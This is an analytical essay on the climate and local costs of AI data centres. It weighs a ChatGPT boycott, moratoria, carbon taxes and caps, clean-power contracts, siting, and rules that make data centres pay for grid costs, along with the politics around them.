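Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites data from the market research firm Sensor Tower showing that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day. Claude, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. ChatGPT's daily American users fell 13% that Saturday but were only 2% lower than a week earlier, and its worldwide daily users rose 3% on the Monday.

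The boycott may have helped win a concession. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that Altman said OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and planned to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. He was facing criticism from many directions, so it is unclear how much the boycott contributed.

The boycott had little effect on revenue. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto (2026) calculates that if 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, or 0.4% of its revenue target for the year. The campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures, but the Effective Altruism Forum commenter noticed that the counter seemed to include people who had not cancelled a subscription. ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot app market had already fallen from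 69% to 45% in the year before the Pentagon deal, which suggests that competition moved more users than the boycott did.

If all 2.5 million people had been sending 20 prompts a day and had stopped using chatbots, they would have avoided about 2,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, or 0.001% of data centres' emissions. But the campaign asked people to switch chatbots. The Guardian article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the great boycotts succeeded because buying another brand was easy, and tells readers to try an alternative to ChatGPT.

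When customers can easily switch brands, a boycott can hurt one company but does little to reduce total consumption. In 2023, Bud Light's American sales fell by roughly a quarter after conservatives boycotted it over a promotion with a transgender influencer, and many of its drinkers bought other beers. The Nestlé boycott that began in 1977 changed how the company sold baby formula, and its organisers suspended it in 1984 after Nestlé agreed to follow international rules on marketing it.

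A boycott of all generative AI would be a better test of whether refusal can cut emissions, because participants would have no equivalent product to switch to. That would also make it harder to sustain. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) called for such a boycott in September, but for safety reasons.

The closest precedent for a climate campaign is Greenpeace's "Unfriend Coal", which pressed Facebook in 2010 and 2011 to stop powering its data centres with coal. The campaign didn't require people to leave Facebook, and Greenpeace organised much of it there. In December 2011, Facebook agreed to prefer sites with access to clean power. De Fine Licht likewise thinks universities could achieve more by acting together as customers than by banning AI separately, since a ban may only lead students to use it in secret.

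### Do small green acts crowd out larger ones?

Psychologists call it moral licensing when one good act makes people feel free to do less afterwards. Klesel and Messer cite mixed evidence. People who buy electric cars are also more likely to save energy in other ways, but some owners feel less guilty about driving. Another study found that people who were environmentally careful at home were the most likely to use the highest-carbon transport on holiday, though income could explain part of that.

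Their own experiment found no sign of licensing. People who chose the "efficient" model sent a median of 4.5 prompts, compared with 4 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. But they calculated that the test had only about a 5% chance of detecting a difference that size, and a single short session can't show whether people later fly more.

Studies of support for climate policy give stronger evidence of crowding out. Seth Werfel (2017, *Nature Climate Change*) ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. Those he asked to list their own energy-saving actions were less likely to support a higher carbon tax. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019, in the same journal) found that offering people a mild green-energy measure reduced their support for a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the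 measure would achieve and played down the tax's cost.

Tech Policy Press' *How shifting responsibility for AI harms undermines democratic accountability* argues that focusing on individual responsibility for AI's harms hides the failures of companies and governments, but it does not measure this effect. No study has tested whether people who give up LLMs become less likely to support climate policy. If they do, the Hagmann experiments suggest that campaigners should be frank about how little a chatbot emits.

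Even a rare side effect could outweigh the direct saving in emissions. If every thousand people who gave up a chatbot took one extra return flight across the Atlantic between them, it would cancel the group's saving for the year, and one fewer flight would double it.

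## Which policies would reduce the harm?

Policies that clean up power plants and make data centres pay their own costs would probably reduce the harm more than restrictions on AI. Blocking a data centre cuts emissions only if it isn't built elsewhere. Almost all of these measures apply to all data centres, because regulators can't see which servers run language models.

The table estimates how several measures would change the emissions of one 100-megawatt data centre in the United States. That is about the average size of American data centres due to open between 2024 and 2030, according to *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026). At 67% load, the site would use 587 GWh a year. The paper's marginal emission rates range from about 410 to 670 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour across the country's regions. At 550 grams, roughly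 the middle, the site would emit about 320,000 tonnes a year.

| What happens | Change, tonnes of CO2 a year |
|---|---|
| The state refuses a permit and nobody builds elsewhere | −320,000 |
| The state refuses, and the company builds in the region with the dirtiest marginal power | +70,000 |
| The company moves to the region with the cleanest marginal power | −80,000 |
| The company buys certificates from an old hydroelectric dam | 0 |
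| The company's contract gets a new wind farm built that matches 80% of its use | −260,000 |
| The company burns gas in small turbines on site instead of using the grid | +50,000 |
| The company pays the full cost of its power lines | 0 |
| Any of these, where a binding cap covers all the power plants involved | 0 |

### Bans and pauses

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and started again in 2022, with small quotas and strict efficiency rules. Over the next few years, developers built heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Singapore generates almost all its electricity from gas, while Malaysia burns a lot of coal, so each server that went to Johor instead probably caused more emissions. However, land and power are cheaper in Johor, so some of those data centres would have gone there anyway.

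The first statewide moratorium in the United States came later, on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul of New York paused state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more. The order lasts until officials finish a study of the industry's effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed end date, according to *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Foley. The largest data centres had mostly gone to other states, as ABC11 reported in *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Even so, projects totalling more than 12 GW, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in New York, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

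Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on new data centers above 20 MW, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

Most restrictions on data centres are local. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 603 local restrictions in 445 counties by October 2026, including 534 adopted that year. More than half of the counties had no recorded data centre project when they acted. Construction had started on 16% of projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, compared with 47% of other projects. But most of the projects in the first group were announced in 2026 and had had less than a year to start. After adjusting for announcement date and project size, Miklian finds a gap of 7.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

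Many pauses also exempt the projects that people are angry about. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications in March 2026 but let two existing projects continue under the old rules. Ten of the 24 cancelled projects in Miklian's early-restriction group were cancelled before the county acted.

A pause would matter more in a state that developers favour. Texas, Virginia and Georgia have the most planned capacity. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an opinion piece that favours restrictions, reports that the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine want pauses and that the governor-elect of Texas called for one during the campaign. *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026), by the European campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, reports calls for an immediate moratorium on large data centres across Europe.

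A national pause would be harder to avoid. Based on forecasts from the IEA and Berkeley Lab, American data centres may use 210 to 450 TWh more electricity in 2030 than now. At 550 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, generating that electricity would emit 115 to 250 million tonnes a year, or 0.3% to 0.6% of the world's energy-related CO2. A pause would prevent less than this, because some of the computing would move abroad.

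A ban would also be an expensive way to avoid the damage. At Couch's rate, customers pay more than $10 for each kilowatt-hour that coding agents use, and each kilowatt-hour does about 10 cents of damage. Most of the $10 pays for chips and staff that society could use for something else, so the loss from a ban is much less than $10. But a ban would be worthwhile on environmental grounds only if almost none of that spending brought a net benefit. New clean power can avoid most of the damage for a few cents per kilowatt-hour.

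### Taxes and reporting rules

No large country appears to tax AI use directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that governments might take around 3% of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. For Couch's day with agents, the tax would be 45 to 60 cents, several times the 13 cents of environmental damage. It would be the same whether the servers ran on wind or coal, so it would give companies no reason to buy cleaner power. It would also collect nothing from free users. The tax makes more sense as a response to inequality.

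Governments have more experience with removing subsidies. Sweden ended its tax discount on data centres' electricity in 2023, and Maine abolished its tax breaks for data centres in 2026 even though the moratorium failed. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption with a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion. Ending exemptions mainly stops a transfer from taxpayers to companies, and it cuts emissions only if fewer data centres open as a result.

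Reporting rules could provide some of the missing data on AI's energy use. Since 2024 the European Union has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy a model consumed, but they give this information to regulators and do not have to publish it. Neither rule requires companies to publish how much electricity a typical request uses.

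Mandatory reporting can change companies' behaviour somewhat. Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Liang found in 2021 that American power plants cut their emissions per unit of electricity by about 7% after they had to report emissions to a federal register. But companies that also owned plants outside the register let those plants get dirtier. A rule that covered only large data centres, or only the grid power they buy, could likewise increase emissions from the sources it left out.

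### The Antalya pledge

Turkey launched the Antalya AI Pledge with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) at the COP31 climate talks on 16 November 2026. ITU (2026) announced commitments to "measurable actions", but the text, COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, contains no numerical targets. Signatories agree to power AI infrastructure sustainably, "for example by" raising the share of clean energy, and to support reporting on AI's environmental impact. These objectives are voluntary and create no new obligations. Governments can also select further commitments in an annex, such as asking AI providers to disclose energy data. Signatories will review progress at each climate summit until 2030.

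Ninety organisations and governments, including nine countries, endorsed the pledge at its launch. South Korea was the only one of these countries with a large AI industry, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). The pledge therefore leaves out the companies and governments responsible for most of the growth. It may be most useful for encouraging common methods of measurement, which could later support binding rules.

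Amazon would not comment on the pledge but pointed to its own new target, to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Because the target limits emissions per kilowatt-hour, Amazon could meet it and still emit more from electricity if its use grows more than 2.9-fold over those 11 years. The biggest technology companies' combined electricity use grew 3.4-fold in the three years to 2025.

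### Carbon prices and caps

A carbon tax sets a price for each tonne of emissions and lets the total vary, so using less AI can reduce emissions. Under a cap, the government fixes the total and issues that number of permits, which companies can trade. Using less AI then frees permits for other companies to use, so total emissions may not fall.

Suppose a country caps emissions at 10 million tonnes a year, and permits cost $80 a tonne. Power plants emit 0.4 million tonnes to supply a large data centre. A cement works can capture 0.4 million tonnes of its emissions for $79 a tonne, so it does that instead of buying permits. Then the data centre closes. The power plants need 0.4 million fewer permits, and the price falls to $78. The cement works now saves money by switching off its capture equipment and buying the spare permits.

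| Policy | Data centre, million tonnes | Cement works | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, data centre open | 0.4 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Cap, data centre closed | 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| $80 tax, data centre open | 0.4 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| $80 tax, data centre closed | 0 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| No carbon policy, data centre open | 0.4 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| No carbon policy, data centre closed | 0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 |

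Closing the data centre cuts emissions by 0.4 million tonnes under a tax or with no policy, and has no effect on them under the cap. Opening a data centre under the cap also leaves emissions unchanged, but it raises the price of permits, so factories and households pay more.

Real caps are looser than this one. The European Union's cap covers power plants and heavy industry, whose emissions fell by about half between 2005 and 2024. Since 2023 the EU has cancelled some surplus permits, so part of a cut in emissions made now can be permanent. The north-eastern American states that share a cap on power plants release extra permits when the price passes a threshold, so heavy demand from data centres could raise total emissions. These states also import electricity from states without a cap. China's carbon market has so far limited emissions per unit of output, which lets total emissions grow.

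Texas, Ohio and Georgia do not cap emissions from power plants, but the European Union does. Restricting data centres can therefore cut emissions in much of the United States, where demand is growing fastest, but would do much less in Europe, where using less electricity mostly frees permits for other emitters. The same applies to individuals who give up coding agents, which may reduce the gas burned for power if the agents run on American servers.

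A carbon price would affect data centres mostly through the power they buy. At $200 a tonne, it would add about 9 cents to a kilowatt-hour from a typical American gas plant and nothing to one from a wind farm. Users of coding agents would barely notice the increase, but an operator that relied on gas would have a strong reason to switch to cleaner power. Britain added its own carbon tax to the European permit price in 2013, and coal's share of its electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to 2% in 2019. Pollution rules and new wind farms also helped.

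A carbon price applies to every source of emissions at once, so nobody has to decide whether AI replies or air conditioning are a better use of electricity. But voters often dislike it. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, and Canada dropped its carbon charge on consumers in 2025. The United States has never had a national carbon price.

### Standards for power plants

Regulators can also limit what each plant emits. At Southaven, requiring filters on every turbine would prevent most of the modelled deaths without shutting down any servers, so ending the exemption for mobile turbines would be an inexpensive way to reduce the harm.

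CO2 is harder to filter. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required new gas plants that run much of the time to capture 90% of their CO2 by 2032. A year later, the Trump administration proposed repealing the rule. Standards for new plants also make old plants relatively cheaper to run, so owners keep them open longer. A standard limits emissions per kilowatt-hour, so total emissions can still grow with demand.

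Some standards apply to the data centre itself, such as a 2023 German law that requires most data centres opening from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 and reuse some of their waste heat. Lowering PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 cuts a site's electricity use by a seventh. Borenstein and McDermott report an IEA estimate that heat from data centres could warm around 10% of European homes by 2030, but only if cities build the pipes to carry it.

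### When a clean-power contract adds supply

The German law also requires data centres to match half of their electricity use with renewable power from 2024 and all of it from 2027. They can do this with certificates, including ones from old dams, so the rule may change company reports more than the electricity system. Ireland's regulator chose a stricter rule in December 2025. After a transition of several years, large new data centres must match at least 80% of their annual use with additional renewable generation in Ireland. They must also provide generators or batteries that can cover their demand, which operators will probably do mostly with gas.

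Buying clean power adds to the supply if the plant would not be running without the buyer. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed in 2019, and the owner is restarting it because of the contract. Amazon has contracted for up to 1,920 MW from another Pennsylvania nuclear plant that was already running. That power used to supply other customers, and other plants, mostly gas, will have to replace it.

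Even a contract with a new wind farm may not increase the total capacity built if something other than funding limits construction. Suppose developers want to build 800 MW of wind farms in a region, but the grid company can connect only 500 MW this year. If a data centre signs a contract for 200 MW and its wind farm is among those connected, another 200 MW has to wait, and the region still gains 500 MW. The contract would add the full 200 MW if the grid company could connect everything that developers could finance and no bank would have funded the data centre's wind farm without the contract.

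The timing of clean power also matters, because a solar farm does not displace the gas plant that powers the servers at midnight. In a 2024 modelling study in *Joule*, Qingyu Xu, Jesse Jenkins and colleagues at Princeton University found that buying enough clean power to match a company's annual use had little effect on long-run emissions, while matching it hour by hour reduced them much more. Hourly matching costs more, since the buyer has to pay for batteries or for plants that run at night. Large companies resisted hourly matching in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's consultation.

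### Does location matter?

In *Nature Sustainability* in November 2025, Tianqi Xiao, Fengqi You and colleagues at Cornell University estimated that better locations, cleaner grids and more efficient operation could together cut the CO2 emissions of American AI servers by about 73% and their water use by 86%, compared with the worst case. They recommend putting servers in windy states with low water stress, such as Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota.

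Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues studied data centres of all kinds. They attributed about 97% of the projected growth in emissions between 2024 and 2030 to greater electricity use, and about 3% to building in regions with dirtier marginal power. They concluded that steering data centres to regions with cleaner power would do little to reduce emissions.

This conclusion goes further than the calculation supports. The 3% measures how much companies' existing plans shift towards dirtier grids, so it shows that location isn't causing the growth, but not what a government could achieve by steering the same buildings to the cleanest regions. The paper's own rates suggest that building a data centre in the cleanest region instead of a mid-range one would cut its marginal CO2 by about a quarter. Damage from local air pollution varies more, from about $4 per MWh in the best region to $17 in the worst.

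A quarter is a useful saving, but growth could overwhelm it. If companies opened every data centre they had announced, electricity use would rise from 230 TWh in 2025 to 2,086 TWh in 2030, about ninefold. Cutting emissions by a quarter would still leave them nearly seven times as high. The paper's authors treat this growth as an upper limit because companies will cancel many projects. (Their estimate that emissions would rise 61-fold from 2024 doesn't fit these electricity figures and is probably a mistake, so the exact 97% is less certain too.)

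The Cornell study's 73% needs a similar adjustment, because it is a reduction from the worst case and combines location with two other measures. Faster clean-up of the grid cuts emissions by about 15% on its own, and better cooling and busier servers cut them by about 7%. A few data centres can use a windy region's spare clean power, but if thousands arrived, utilities would have to burn more gas or build new plants. Fengqi You told Borenstein and McDermott that AI's footprint depends on where companies build, how efficiently they operate and how they supply the electricity. The studies are compatible if location offers a moderate saving per data centre while total emissions depend mostly on how many open and what powers them.

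Location also matters for fairness. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that planned data centres are going to neighbourhoods with a slightly higher median income than places without them ($91,600 against $85,700), less poverty (11% against 14%) and a slightly higher share of white residents. This contradicts the common assumption that they go to disadvantaged areas. The neighbourhoods are also much less densely populated, with 383 people per square kilometre against 2,089.

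These averages cover the places that host data centers and don't show who breathes the pollution from the power plants. Individual sites such as Southaven can still burden mostly Black communities. Rural counties may also have few planners and lawyers, which puts them at a disadvantage in negotiations with some of the world's richest companies.

### Making data centres pay their own costs

In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved a special price schedule for AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, when it had requests for about 30 GW of new data centres. Operators of new data centres larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a start-up period of up to four years. They must also show that they can afford these payments, and they must pay a fee if they pull out.

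Suppose a company asks for 200 MW but uses only 50 MW, and the grid charge is $8 per kilowatt a month. An ordinary customer would pay $4.8 million a year for 50 MW. Under the new rule, the company pays for 170 MW, or $16.3 million a year, so households are less likely to pay for idle equipment.

After the change, the requests fell to about 13 GW. Companies that weren't serious about building had no reason to keep paying for a place, and the utility could plan for fewer new lines. The schedule doesn't protect households from higher wholesale prices, which accounted for two thirds of the increase in the Texas model of household costs. It also doesn't cut emissions, and could raise them if companies avoid the grid and burn gas on site, as some in central Ohio already plan to do.

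The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a national and voluntary version. In Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the official text, President Trump proclaimed on 4 March 2026 that the companies "guarantee that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs". Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed first. EPA (2026) lists five commitments:

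1. Build, bring or buy new power supply.
2. Pay for all new power lines and other delivery equipment.
3. Pay negotiated rates whether or not they use the electricity.
4. Invest in local hiring and training.
5. Work with grid operators on reliability, including by offering backup generators when power is scarce.

The first three commitments, if companies kept them, would address the main ways data centres raise bills. New supply would limit wholesale prices, and the third commitment would protect households if a planned data centre never opened. But the pledge doesn't require clean power, so a company can meet it by building gas plants. Backup generators mostly burn diesel, so the fifth commitment could worsen local air quality on hot days.

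By July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had joined the pledge, according to Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*. The pledge isn't legally binding, and a lawyer for a Californian consumer group told Boak and Daly that some signatories were opposing state laws that would force them to keep their promises. Colman, Miller and Long (2026), in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge*, reported that energy market experts doubted from the start that it would protect households. Nobody has published evidence that it has lowered bills.

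Congress has been working on a binding version. In November 2026 the Senate voted 62–33 for a bill that would require federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports one sponsor's estimate that they would pay about $55 billion towards power lines over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy. If American households would otherwise have paid all of the extra $35 billion, the bill would save each of them about $2 a month.

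### Flexible demand and faster connections

Grid companies build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so a data centre that can cut its use in those hours needs less new equipment. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that existing American grids could supply 76 GW of new load if the new customers cut 0.25% of their annual use, equal to about 22 hours at full power. Operators could delay training runs, move requests to another region or use batteries. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets the grid operator disconnect large new customers in an emergency.

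Flexible demand would lower costs for households, since a new customer who needs no new lines helps pay for the existing ones. The effect on emissions is less certain, because existing power plants would run for more hours and many of them burn gas or coal. A company can also be flexible by switching to diesel generators during a heatwave, but this pollutes the air when it is already bad.

Faster grid connections would let clean-power contracts add more supply and give data centres less reason to burn gas on site. By the end of 2024, developers had asked to connect around 2,300 GW of power plants and batteries to American grids, mostly solar, storage and wind. Many projects wait five years, and most never open. Faster connections would also let data centres open sooner, so emissions would fall only if clean plants were connected at least as fast. The Senate bill would speed up permits for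 power plants, including gas plants, and for power lines.

### Does opposition to AI help climate policy?

Some climate campaigners see data centres as a way to reach people who ignore arguments about warming. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 39% of Americans thought that data centres harm the environment and 4% that they help it. By Miklian's count, voters took the restrictive side in all 42 local ballot questions about data centres in November 2026, mostly in places that had voted for Trump. Bloomberg found one town in favour, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) describes a memo in which the campaign group Climate Power tells Democrats that the issue gives them an opening on energy costs and the environment.

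Georgia offers the best evidence that concern over electricity costs can influence energy policy. Anger over bills helped Democrats win seats on the state's Public Service Commission, and in November 2026 they gained control of it for the first time since 1996. The commission decides which power plants the state's main utility may build, so the result could affect emissions for decades. The Senate bill is another example. It combined the rules on data centres' costs with faster permits for power lines, which wind and solar farms need, and won votes from both parties.

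Anger at data centres often extends to clean energy. Counties that pause data centres are also blocking solar farms, wind farms and batteries, according to Heatmap's *Why Data Centers Are Turning People Against Renewables*. Alabama lawmakers considered banning solar farms because of one project meant to offset the power use of a Meta data centre. In Heatmap's polling, Republicans and independents found the prospect of nearby wind or solar farms a convincing reason to oppose a data centre, though they found new gas plants a more convincing one. A rule that required a new wind farm for every data centre could therefore provoke opposition to both.

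In the same year that Governor Hochul paused large data centres in New York, she weakened the state's greenhouse gas targets, citing energy costs for consumers. Voters who worry about their bills may support both decisions. The pause has a small climate effect because few of the largest data centres were going to New York, while the targets cover the state's cars, boilers and power plants.

Climate groups are divided too. Transcend's *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* reports that more than 500 organisations, including Greenpeace USA, signed a letter asking Congress for a national moratorium, but the Sierra Club and some other large groups did not. Route Fifty's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (2026) counts more than 800 local groups opposing data centres, but raises the possibility that the issue will become partisan, as climate and energy did. Axios' *Democrats see pollution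 as next data center battle line* (2026) reports that Democratic strategists already plan to use data centres' pollution to energise voters. That could speed up the shift.

Nobody has measured whether people who campaign against data centres become more likely to support a carbon price or cleaner power plants. So far they have mostly won pauses, the end of some tax breaks and promises about electricity bills, none of which does much to cut emissions. They would probably achieve more for the climate by demanding new clean electricity supply as a condition of each permit, but a council that wants to keep a data centre out entirely has little reason to ask for that.
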